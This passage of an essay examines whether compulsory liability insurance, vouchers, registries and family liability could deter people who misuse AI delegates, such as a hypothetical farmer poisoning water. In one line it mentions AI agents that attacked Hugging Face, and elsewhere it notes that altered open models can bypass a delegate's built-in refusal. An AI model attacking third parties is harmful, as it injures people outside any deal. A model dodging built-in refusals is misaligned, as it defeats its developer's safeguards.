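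Suicide attacks provide a rough comparison. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, used Israeli security records to identify 150 Palestinians who carried out or attempted one between September 2000 and December 2005. In a population of three to four million, that is roughly eight people per million a year. The number of attackers fell from 59 in 2002 to 13 in 2005, and they came from only 43 of 683 towns and villages.

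Unlike the farmer, these attackers lived through a violent uprising, and armed groups recruited and sent them. This suggests that people who would act alone in peacetime are rarer. But the farmer doesn't need a group to supply him, because his delegate can do much of what a group's bomb-maker would have done. Since these differences change the estimate in opposite directions, one in a million is a reasonable figure to calculate with, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

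Reducing the number of such people may help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. If the number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely, halving the number of attackers covers about three-tenths of one step, or 5 percent of the range. If the range has only three steps, halving covers 10 percent. Stopping 99 attackers out of 100 covers two steps, which would remove between a third and two-thirds of the risk, but if the technology lets one person destroy everything, every attacker has to be stopped.

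### Looking for one person in a million

Suppose that one principal in a million is an attacker who will do $1 billion of harm within the year, 20 times the damage to the town's water. An insurer that can't tell attackers from anyone else has to charge each principal $1,000. The farmer can afford that, but somebody who wants a delegate to write letters may decide to do without one.

Suppose the insurer has a test that catches 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million principals, it flags about 10,000 innocent people and, 99 times out of 100, the attacker. The flagged group's expected harm is $990 million, so the fair premium is about $99,000 each. The group that passes includes an attacker only one time in 100, so its expected harm is $10 million, or about $10 each. An attacker who passes therefore pays about $10, a hundredth of what he would have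 paid if the insurer had no test.

The table shows what a better test would do.

| Test | Innocent people flagged, per million | Premium if flagged | Premium for an attacker who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | $1,000 |
| Catches 99%, flags 1% of others | 10,000 | $99,000 | $10 |
| Catches 99%, flags 0.01% of others | 100 | $9.8 million | $10 |
| Catches 99.9%, flags 1% of others | 10,000 | $100,000 | $1 |

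Reducing the test's false alarms makes the premium unaffordable for anyone it flags, but does not stop an attacker who passes. Catching more attackers makes cover even cheaper for those the test misses.

The premium wouldn't stay at $99,000, because hardly any innocent person would pay that much for a delegate, while an attacker might sell his house to do it. If one in ten of the flagged innocents paid and every flagged attacker did, the fair premium would rise to about $989,000. More innocent people would then drop out, and the price would keep rising until it had the same effect as refusing everyone who was flagged.

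All this assumes that the insurer would owe the full $1 billion. If each principal carries only $5 million of cover, the premium without a test is $5. With the first test, it is $495 for a flagged person and about five cents for everyone else. The farmer could afford even the $495, so he doesn't need to fool the test.

Refusing cover avoids this problem, because a refusal stops a flagged attacker however much he would pay. It also shuts out 10,000 innocent people. If a delegate is worth $5,000 a year to each of them, they lose $50 million a year in total, while the refusals prevent $990 million of harm on average, provided that people without cover can't act. In a country with 200 million principals, insurers would refuse two million innocent people and 198 attackers, and two other attackers would still get cover.

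Using the test only to decide whom to examine more closely would cost less. At $200 each, interviewing the 10,000 people flagged per million clients would cost about $2 million. If the interview were as accurate as the first test and independent of it, about 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and the attacker would be caught 98 times out of 100. But the two may not be independent, because an attacker who has rehearsed a story for the application form will probably tell it well in the interview.

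The insurer would also have little reason to pay for the first test. With a $5 million limit, the test saves it at most $4.95 per client, while the public gains up to $990. An insurer that considered only its own costs would therefore spend far too little on finding attackers.

### Why ordinary policies leave out deliberate harm

Even $4.95 is too generous, because that figure depends on the insurer paying for harm a client does on purpose. Gilles notes that liability insurance "almost always excludes intentional torts", or deliberate civil wrongs. Victims can then claim only from the wrongdoer's own assets, which for most people would cover little of the harm.

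Insurers have good reasons to exclude deliberate harm. They set premiums for events that clients would rather avoid, but a client who plans to cause a loss can buy a policy just beforehand. He can also profit, for example by smashing his cousin's $50,000 boat and splitting the insurer's payment with the cousin. Covering such losses would raise premiums for honest clients.

Under a compulsory scheme, an insurer that correctly guessed the farmer's plan would lose nothing by selling him a policy, because the exclusion means it would never have to pay for the poisoning. The premium therefore includes no charge for malice, and screening for malice saves the insurer no money.

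The exclusion could also hurt the victims of people who are only reckless. After the pond seller contaminates the water, his insurer could try to avoid paying $5 million by arguing that he must have intended the contamination, because he read the warning and cancelled the test. The insurer would probably lose, since courts usually ask whether someone wanted to cause harm or was nearly certain it would follow, and his delegate had put the chance at 1 percent. But the town might wait years for its money.

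The same exclusion limits compulsory insurance for gun owners. Supporters hope that lower premiums would reward owners who buy safes and trigger locks. San Jose, California, adopted a requirement in 2022 that owners have cover for accidental use. Only about one in a hundred American gun deaths is an accident. Most of the others are suicides, for which there is usually nobody else to sue, or homicides, which the exclusion leaves uncovered. A law requiring cover for deliberate shootings would oblige owners to buy something that insurers don't ordinarily sell.

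Insurance can still discourage the carelessness that makes some deliberate shootings possible. Suppose a thief takes a pistol from an unlocked car and shoots a stranger. Where the law holds the owner liable for his carelessness, his insurer may have to pay, so it has a reason to ask whether he locks his car. A similar rule could cover a principal who leaves his delegate logged in on a shared computer, or a laboratory that posts an organism to the farmer without checking who he is. The premium would still influence the laboratory, even though the farmer ignores it.

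### Vouchers that can lock up their clients

Hanson's scheme has no exclusion for intent, because vouchers exist to pay for deliberate crimes. A voucher can take on that risk because it would have powers that no motor insurer has. In *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers*, Hanson argues that when a client seems about to hurt somebody, his voucher usually has the strongest interest in stopping him. He expects nearly every contract to let the voucher use force against its own client, both to punish him and to prevent harm. The voucher is also liable if a bystander gets hurt.

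So this scheme would stop the farmer by physically restraining him. How much evidence the voucher would want before detaining him depends on its costs. Suppose it would owe $5 million for the poisoning, and detaining the farmer until the danger passed would cost it $50,000. Detaining him would save the voucher money on average if the chance that he means it exceeds 1 percent. A voucher that followed this rule could lock up as many as 99 innocent clients for every attacker, on evidence that no criminal court would accept. It would not detain someone flagged by the first test, because one chance in 10,000 of a $5 million fine is an expected loss of only about $500.

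Readers of the post asked who would make the voucher keep its contract. An imprisoned client may be unable to sue or collect evidence, and the contract could send disputes to an arbitrator who depends on vouchers for business. Hanson answers worries about force by saying that both sides agreed to it beforehand, but this is less convincing when the law compels everyone to sign with a voucher.

On Overcoming Bias he suggests that a new contract might not cover crimes the client had already planned, so the previous voucher would pay for those. If the farmer made his plan in March, changed vouchers in April and carried it out in June, the March voucher would owe the fine. This rule would be useful in any compulsory scheme because it would give each voucher a reason to look closely at clients who leave suddenly. Somebody would have to prove when the plan began, and the delegate's logs might well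 show it.

### Making friends and relatives pay

Someone who expects to die may still care what happens to his family. This restores his *L* and gives the people around him a reason to watch him. In Hanson's scheme, friends can accept liability for one another in return for lower premiums.

Israel has used a compulsory version of family liability for decades. Its army demolishes or seals the homes of Palestinians who carried out attacks, helped with them or are suspected of either, although relatives usually live there too. A British regulation from 1945 provides the legal power. The National's *Destruction of West Bank home sparks debate on Israeli policy* (2021) cites a UN count of around 2,000 homes since 1967.

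Benmelech and his co-authors tested whether this reduced suicide attacks. They used records of 628 punitive demolitions from the human rights organisation B'Tselem and the home district of each of the 150 attackers. For each of 16 districts in each month, they modelled the expected number of attackers as

exp(*β* × punitive demolitions in the previous month + other factors).

The other factors include a term for each district and one for each year. Violent districts have both more attackers and more demolitions, so without the district terms, demolitions appear to go with more attacks. When those terms are included, *β* is −0.0607, so each demolition multiplies the expected number of attackers from that district in the next month by 0.941. A rise of one standard deviation, about two demolitions, goes with 11.7 percent fewer attackers.

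In absolute terms the effect is small. An average district produced about 0.15 attackers a month, so a fall of 5.9 percent means roughly one attacker fewer for every 110 or so homes. About six and a half people lived in each home, which means that more than 700 people lost their homes for each attacker deterred. (The ratio would be better in the most violent districts, where demolitions were concentrated.)

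Benmelech and colleagues considered whether arrests or curfews after an attack explained the result. They dropped the cases in which the army had demolished a house within a month of an attack, when demolitions were most likely to coincide with arrests and curfews, and the estimate barely changed. They couldn't control for arrests directly because no figures by district existed.

The effect faded over the following months, and demolitions in neighbouring districts made no significant difference. That is strange if attackers were weighing the danger to their own families, because the threat applied everywhere and all the time. The three economists suggest that attackers are short-sighted. A ruined house nearby may work mainly as a reminder. The method would also miss any steady effect of simply having the policy.

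They also found that demolishing homes for military reasons, regardless of who lived there, was associated with more suicide attacks. An increase of one standard deviation, about eight homes, was associated with 48.7 percent more attackers. This result is statistically significant only when they exclude Rafah, a town on the Egyptian border where the army destroyed hundreds of houses.

Freedman and Klor (2022), in *When Deterrence Backfires*, looked at opinion polls from the same years to see why. Palestinians' political views hardened after non-punitive demolitions but not after punitive ones, and more attacks followed in the districts where views hardened. Freedman and Klor concede that punitive demolitions contain an element of collective punishment, and they advise caution in applying their results elsewhere.

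Other evidence is less favourable. According to the law website Just Security, Israel stopped the practice in 2005 after a military commission concluded that it didn't deter attackers and increased hatred. The government resumed it in 2014, after the abduction and murder of three Jewish teenagers. Klor, who worked on both studies, said in a 2021 interview, *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?*, that the evidence was mixed. The 2015 study counts only suicide attacks, so it would miss any rise in other attacks.

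The moral objection would stand even if the policy deterred every attacker, although more people might then think the harm justified. Jessica Montell, who directs the Israeli rights group HaMoked, told The National that the policy means "intentionally targeting innocent people" in the hope of deterring others. A child who loses her bedroom because of what her brother did has done nothing wrong, and the policy makes her suffer to deter strangers.

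Critics also call home demolition illegal because the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing someone for an offence that he or she "has not personally committed", as The Media Line's *Israel's Punitive Home Demolition Policy* reports. The Israeli Supreme Court has answered that demolition is a deterrent, not a punishment. In *HaMoked*, which Versa summarises in English, the court held that demolishing a proven attacker's home is not a prohibited collective punishment, but it asked for periodic research into whether the policy works.

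Some of the Israeli Supreme Court's own judges doubt that punishment and deterrence can be clearly separated. Justice Mazuz argued this in a 2015 dissent described in Versa's *The Israeli Supreme Court on Military Demolition of Palestinian Homes*, and Lawfare adds that he saw evidence that the 1945 regulation was designed to punish as well as deter. Critics also object that the demolitions are discriminatory. *House Demolitions* points out that Israel has never used the measure against the homes of Jews who committed terrorism. The International Court of Justice considered punitive demolitions as a possible form of discrimination in its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*.

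Taking the attacker's own estate is easier to defend, because relatives lose only what they would have inherited. Lawfare reports that Israel sued the heirs of attackers in Jerusalem for close to $3 million to recover the cost of benefits for the victims' families. This restores an *L* of up to $100,000 for the farmer, if he cares about his heirs and they can't hide the money first.

Hanson's friends differ from these relatives because they would choose to sign, though they might have little choice if one of them couldn't afford cover without the others. Their incentives also change over time. Suppose five friends would each owe $100,000 if the farmer attacked. If they put the chance of that at one in a million, watching him is worth ten cents to each of them, so they don't bother. If he starts talking about the reservoir and they raise their estimate to one in ten, stopping him is worth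 $10,000 to each of them. But once he has attacked, they gain by hiding the evidence. A contract could reduce that problem by waiving the debt of any friend who reported him in time.

Joint liability might also help screen users, since people who know the farmer could refuse to sign for him. But they would also refuse some harmless people, and it would exclude anyone who has no friends to ask.

### What cover can still do

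No premium would have deterred the farmer, but his victims still need money. A law could make insurers pay victims of deliberate harm up to the policy limit and then recover what they can from the attacker. If each policy covered $5 million and one policyholder in a million attacked each year, this would add $5 a year to each premium, so insurers could charge everyone the same without identifying the dangerous ones. A public compensation fund paid for by a small levy would do the same. But the money would run out quickly in a large attack, since $5 million is half a percent of a $1 billion loss.

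Early detection could prevent the harm. Bostrom says that whether the authorities can intercept an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from legitimate activity. The farmer's preparations would be fairly slow and visible, because he has to find a strain, order it and wait for delivery, and his delegate records each step. But they would be hard to tell from legitimate work if a water researcher would order the same strain. An insurer that reads the logs could ask him what the strain is for, or call the police, but only if he gives his real instructions to the delegate whose logs it reads.

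Bostrom thinks that if materials for mass destruction were everywhere, only a state that could watch everyone closely enough to intercept the first preparations would be safe. He imagines citizens wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that software monitors for suspicious movements. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system because he considers them well known. An insurance requirement that worked against people like the farmer would need some surveillance of this kind, because an insurer can't learn what someone intends from a yearly form.

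Restricting access places less of a burden on everybody. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff at some biology laboratories, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that customers don't own the machines. Checks like these stop a man with $5 million of cover as readily as a man with none. A certificate of insurance could help a laboratory confirm who is ordering, but staff might ask fewer questions if they took the farmer's certificate as proof that somebody had vetted him.

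Such checks matter more when delegates are capable enough to replace accomplices. Bostrom compares weapons that anyone could make in an afternoon with weapons that would take a five-person team a year. In a team of five, any member might back out or talk to the police. If the farmer's delegate does the work of the other four, the laboratory that fills the order may be the only other party with a chance to refuse.

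The delegate could also refuse, if its developer had built it to turn down requests for a waterborne poison. That would stop the farmer more reliably than any premium, unless he ran an altered copy of an openly available model.

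## Who makes sure that everyone is covered?

A premium can change the pond seller's mind only if he has to pay it, and he may choose not to buy the policy. If he skips both the field test and the insurance, he saves $40,000 on the test and $5,000 on the premium, and no insurer examines his microbe.

Supporters call compulsory cover decentralised because competing insurers judge each project and no public office does. But the scheme also needs somebody to

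- require cover and set the amount;
- find out whose delegate did the damage;
- decide whether a victim's claim is good;
- check that insurers can pay;
- deal with people who refuse to buy.

### What the state does in Hanson's version

Hanson leaves most of these jobs to the state, which requires everyone to have a voucher and decides guilt in its own courts. Private parties detect, prosecute and punish crime. In his Overcoming Bias post, he lets bounty hunters pursue anybody, including other enforcers, because he thinks police officers protect one another and competing hunters wouldn't. Judges would then be the only officials with much discretion. A reader objected that some judges have let murderers go free for political or ethnic reasons, and that the profit motive multiplies any injustice already in a legal system.

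Hanson also says that a voucher needs enough money to cover its clients' liabilities, and that it must be clear which voucher is responsible for which client. He doesn't say who would check. Since the law would force people to buy from these firms, the state would presumably have to inspect their accounts and keep a list of their clients.

Hanson would punish every crime with a fine except going without a voucher. He wants strong monitoring and thinks it could make people without vouchers very rare. A fine might not deter someone like the pond seller. Skipping the test and the policy saves him $45,000 and adds less than $3,000 to his expected loss from bad water. If inspectors caught one uninsured seller in ten, a fine would have to exceed about $420,000 to change his mind, but he owns only $300,000, including the profit. If they caught one in five, a fine of about $210,000 would be enough.

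In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor LoPucki observed that governments enforce law in essentially two ways, by taking money and by locking people up. When someone has no money a court can reach, only prison is left. Hanson wants fines to replace most prisons, but he still needs a prison, or something equally unpleasant, for people who won't join his scheme.

### Drivers who ignore the law

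Compulsory car insurance gives some idea of how many people would refuse. LoPucki collected figures from the 1990s, when about 40 American jurisdictions required drivers to have liability cover. In 1995 California's insurance department estimated that 27.5 percent of the state's drivers were uninsured. In Ohio, 6 percent of drivers in accidents in 1994 had no insurance, and the records didn't give the status of another 11 percent. One estimate for 1991 was 17 million uninsured motorists nationwide. These figures show how large evasion can get under a state mandate, but they are three decades old and a poor guide to its level today.

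California's insurance department also reported that in states that had made cover compulsory, the share of insured drivers had settled at about its level before the requirement. Cohen and Dehejia measured a fall of 2.4 percentage points in uninsured driving, which is only slightly more encouraging.

LoPucki says that some legislatures deliberately kept enforcement of compulsory car insurance weak so that people of moderate means could go on driving. In 1990 California repealed a rule requiring drivers to show evidence of insurance at traffic stops. In 1996 its voters rejected, by three to two, a wider change to the insurance system that would have required proof of insurance to register a car. Many states also have "assigned risk" plans, which oblige insurers to accept high-risk drivers at regulated rates below the market price. These plans come close to offering cheap insurance to poor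 people who cause many accidents, although Hanson writes that society withholds it because it wants them off the road. Legislatures might be as reluctant to take away people's AI delegates as they have been to take away their cars.

Overall compliance can also be high while compliance among the reckless is low. Suppose that 20 of 100 pond sellers would skip the field test, and that 15 of the 100 don't buy cover. If all 15 are among the reckless 20, which is quite likely since their premiums are the highest, the rule reaches only five of the 20 people it was written for. Compulsory insurance is also easier to enforce for cars than for delegates, because a car has a number plate and uses public roads.

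### Societies without a state

Some libertarians think people would buy liability insurance without a law requiring it. In *Chaos Theory*, the economist Murphy (2010) describes a society in which contracts replace legislation. An employer asks each new worker to promise in writing not to steal, and to pay whatever a named arbitration firm awards if he does. Shopping centres ask visitors to sign a similar promise not to murder anyone. Since few people could pay the damages for a murder, an insurer co-signs. If a client with no criminal record has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody in a year, and the standard damages are $10 million, the insurer needs to charge him about $10 a year.

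Nobody has to buy this insurance, but life without it would be hard. Murphy thinks an uninsured man could make small one-off purchases but probably couldn't get a full-time job, a bank loan or a credit card. Many neighbourhoods and shops would turn him away. If he committed a serious crime, private detectives could arrest him on almost anyone's land, because property owners would make consent to arrest a condition of entry. Murphy compares this to credit card debt, which most people repay because a bad record would shut them out of borrowing.

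This may well work between people who deal with each other. A shopkeeper who asks about insurance is protecting her own china. But the microbe that the laboratory grows for the pond seller will never be in the laboratory's own water supply. The laboratory profits from filling the order, whether or not he could pay the town for any damage, so it has nothing to gain by asking. The townspeople could boycott any laboratory that serves uninsured customers, but they would first have to know about the microbe, and a laboratory 500 miles away might not need their business.

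Hadfield, a law professor, identifies the same limit in private systems for registering AI agents. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she writes that these systems can manage relations between the parties to a deal and among their own members, but concludes that registration has to be public to address harm to outsiders.

### A refused order, step by step

Hadfield proposes giving every AI agent a public, lasting identity that leads to someone a court can summon. Corporations already have to file an address where people can serve legal papers on them. She notes that the United States has no register specifically for AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots.

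The law would also require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Businesses that failed to check would face a penalty. Suspending an agent's registration would then act as an "off-switch", since the agent could no longer trade lawfully.

Hadfield doesn't ask principals to insure, though she expects that agents able to own property in their own names would need assets or insurance to meet claims against them. A legislature could combine her register with the certificate of cover that Hu and Chen propose, and make the principal the policyholder. The pond seller's order would then go like this:

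1. In January he registers his delegate. The register links it to his name, his address and a digital key that signs its messages.
2. He buys $5 million of cover. The insurer issues a signed certificate that gives the amount, the end date and the activities it covers, which include releasing a new organism only after a field test.
3. In April he tells the delegate to skip the test. The delegate orders 500 litres of the microbe from a laboratory and attaches its identifier and certificate.
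4. The laboratory's software verifies the signature, looks up the delegate in the register, and asks the insurer whether the certificate covers this order.
5. The insurer has received no test result, so it answers no.
6. The laboratory rejects the order. If it had failed to ask, the payment company could have made the same inquiry before moving the money, and the cloud company that runs the delegate could have suspended it.
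7. The seller runs the test and orders again, disputes the decision, or looks for a laboratory that doesn't ask.

Because of that last option, the penalty for not checking matters a great deal, and a laboratory abroad may face none. Even if each laboratory has a 95 percent chance of checking, a delegate that tries 40 of them has an 87 percent chance of finding one that doesn't, and it can send all 40 orders in one morning.

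The register would also help after an accident, because the town could ask laboratories who had ordered that strain. When the town had only an even chance of tracing the microbe, the seller would run his test only if he had to carry about $8.9 million of cover. If the order records made tracing nearly certain, about $4.4 million would be enough.

### Harm that nobody has to approve

The seller may not need a laboratory. If he runs an openly available model on a computer in his shed, no cloud company can suspend it. If he learns from the model how to breed the microbe from his own pond water, he buys nothing that requires a certificate. Hadfield raises the related case of a business that downloads an open model for its own internal use, and leaves open whether the law should require registration checks there. Checking would mean finding out what software people run at home, which is much more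 intrusive than asking laboratories to look at certificates.

Other harms reach the victim without anybody's consent. A rule about refusing uninsured customers wouldn't have protected Hugging Face from the OpenAI agents that attacked it, because they weren't asking to do business with it. Likewise, the hobbyist who breeds microbes at home doesn't need anyone to do business with him once he has his equipment. Refusal works best when a project needs something scarce, such as custom-made DNA, from a supplier who can be fined.

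A person can also present somebody else's certificate. Digital signatures make a certificate hard to forge, but they don't show who gave the order. If the seller's sister has a clean record and a registered delegate, he could ask her to place his order. The insurer would see a project from a new customer with no history of cancelled tests. She would be risking her own record and perhaps her savings, so most people in her position would want to know what the microbe was for.

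### Insurers who sell only the certificate

The seller needs a certificate that the laboratory will accept, but he has little reason to care whether the insurer could pay a claim. Suppose his cousin sets up an insurance company with almost no capital and sells $5 million policies to 20 sellers of untested microbes for $2,000 each, when a fair premium would be $50,000. In about four years out of five there are no claims, and the cousin keeps the $40,000 in premiums. When there is a claim, the company goes bankrupt and the town gets nothing.

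LoPucki predicted that if most people and businesses put their assets beyond the reach of courts, the market for compulsory insurance would stop rewarding solvency. Customers who fear for their own savings choose an insurer that will pay, but customers with nothing to lose choose the cheapest, which may be the one with the least capital. Only regulators would then be checking that insurers were solvent.

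LoPucki argues that a judgment-proof client and his insurer would both prefer a policy that covered nothing but satisfied the law, because it would cost so little. Regulators would therefore also have to set the minimum terms. He cites a 1993 report that taxi drivers were buying cheap personal policies instead of the commercial cover the law required.

The law also has to make insurers pay when a client has lied on his application. LoPucki points out that if a lie cancelled the policy, the insurer would gain from being lied to, since it could collect premiums and refuse every claim. American courts mostly make car insurers pay victims up to the compulsory minimum in such cases, but insurers then lose their usual threat against clients who lie.

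Murphy relies on reputation. In *Law without the State*, an earlier version of his essay published in Mises Daily, he argues that news of an insurer that dodges claims would spread quickly, and that people would become wary of its clients. That is plausible for shoplifting, which produces claims every week. But the cousin's company might go several years without a claim, and could have a good reputation by the time one came.

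Even experts with their own money at stake can misjudge an insurer. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks across the Western world bought protection against mortgage losses from one division of AIG. *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) uses the company's near-collapse as a warning about insurance for AI. The American government committed $182 billion to save AIG and paid out about $142 billion, which it later recovered. If those banks didn't notice that their insurer was weak, a laboratory's ordering software probably wouldn't detect a weak insurer either.

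Hu and Chen's proof assumes that the insurer has locked up enough money to pay claims. An automatic check could confirm this without a regulator if the insurer locked up the full $5 million for each client. But an insurer with 10,000 clients would then have to lock up $50 billion, when $100 million would nearly always be enough if the clients' risks were independent. Someone has to decide how much less than the full amount is safe, as insurance regulators do now.

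### Would the insurers become a government?

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked a similar question about private police. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines people without a government who hire competing agencies to protect their rights. Eventually two agencies disagree about a dispute between their clients. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients leave for the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree to accept a common judge's rulings rather than keep fighting. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one agency or one federation of agencies.

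Nozick then argues that this dominant agency will stop outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Since that leaves the outsiders unable to defend themselves, the agency owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too. The agency thus becomes a minimal state, although nobody set out to create one.

The economist David Friedman, in a passage quoted by the Libertarian Institute, expects each pair of agencies to agree on a court before any dispute arises. Econlib (2008) quotes his example of one agency whose clients favour the death penalty and another whose clients oppose it. If the opponents feel more strongly, the agencies will agree to have no executions in cases between their clients, and the opponents' agency will give up something in return, perhaps by paying the court costs. To Nozick, such a network of agreements would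 look like his third case, a single legal system with many branches.

David Friedman also replies, in a passage on Econlib, that the United States would probably have about 10,000 agencies. Judging by today's police forces, he thinks an agency protecting a million people would be far too large to be efficient. He concedes that two or three agencies might conspire to rule the country, but if a few out of thousands began to act like a government, their clients could hire others for protection.

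Size is a greater advantage for firms in insurance than in policing. The insurer that could manage with $100 million for 10,000 clients needs $10,000 of capital per client. An insurer with 100 such clients would need about $10 million for similar safety, or $100,000 per client. Small insurers can narrow that gap by buying insurance of their own, but the firms that sell it would be large.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* that a coercive monopoly may also re-emerge from the cooperation that keeps the peace between agencies. Agencies that can organise to settle disputes may be able to organise against newcomers. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, disputes the conclusion but calls the argument a major contribution, because earlier critics had hardly tried to explain why agencies would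 collude. One possible reply is that a shared court system holds by itself because any agency that left would lose by it, whereas a price-fixing ring doesn't because each member gains by secretly undercutting the rest.

Insurers of principals would need to cooperate too, since a laboratory won't learn 10,000 kinds of certificate. They would also want to share information about clients, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they pool reports of near misses. Suppose each insurer's test, like the earlier one, catches 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Each insurer refuses the people it flags, and anyone refused may try the next insurer. The table compares insurers whose tests are independent with insurers who share one record.

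| Insurers | An attacker's chance of getting cover | Innocent people refused by all, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2, independent | 2% | 100 |
| 10, independent | 10% | Fewer than 1 |
| 100, independent | 63% | Fewer than 1 |
| Any number, with one shared record | 1% | 10,000 |

When insurers compete, an innocent person whom one insurer has misjudged can turn to another, but so can an attacker. If all the insurers consult the same record and follow the same rule, they act as a single gatekeeper even if they compete on price, and neither person can get cover by switching.

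This can happen without a conspiracy. If each insurer would owe $1 billion for an attack, it would quote a flagged person about $99,000, as in the earlier example, and rivals with the same record would quote about the same. David Friedman's point that 10,000 firms can't conspire doesn't help the people who receive those quotes. With only $5 million at stake, the quote falls to $495, and insurers would turn flagged people away only if they agreed among themselves to do so or the law required it. A rival could profit by insuring people whose risk the record overstates, but it would need another source of information to identify them.

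Under Nozick's idea of compensation, if others may bar people from using an AI delegate because they can't get cover, those people have a claim to some form of cover in return. Assigned-risk plans for drivers provide it by law, but this weakens the price signal. Cheap cover for a restricted delegate, which can write letters but can't hire laboratories, would do less harm.

### Where the enforcer went

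Compulsory cover removes one kind of central authority, since no official has to understand algae or read the pond seller's plans. Insurers can disagree about his microbe without anyone having to settle the matter for the whole country. But to protect strangers downstream, the state has to make laboratories check certificates, and it has to keep the register, approve insurers, run the courts and punish evaders. Murphy's society does without those officials, but nobody in it has a reason to ask on the town's behalf whether the seller is covered.

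Pesce, who favours using insurance to govern AI, accepts that compulsory cover "is itself a state decision". He adds that insurance governs only those who buy it. Armies and treasuries carry their own risks, so some of the most powerful AI systems would have no insurer overseeing them.

Some of the power also moves to the insurers, who in effect license each project. If the shared record confused the careful seller, who ran his test, with a reckless man of the same name, every insurer would decline him in May, the laboratory would reject his order, and he would miss the June season. The law would have to require the record's keeper to give him reasons and hear his appeal, as a licensing board normally must.
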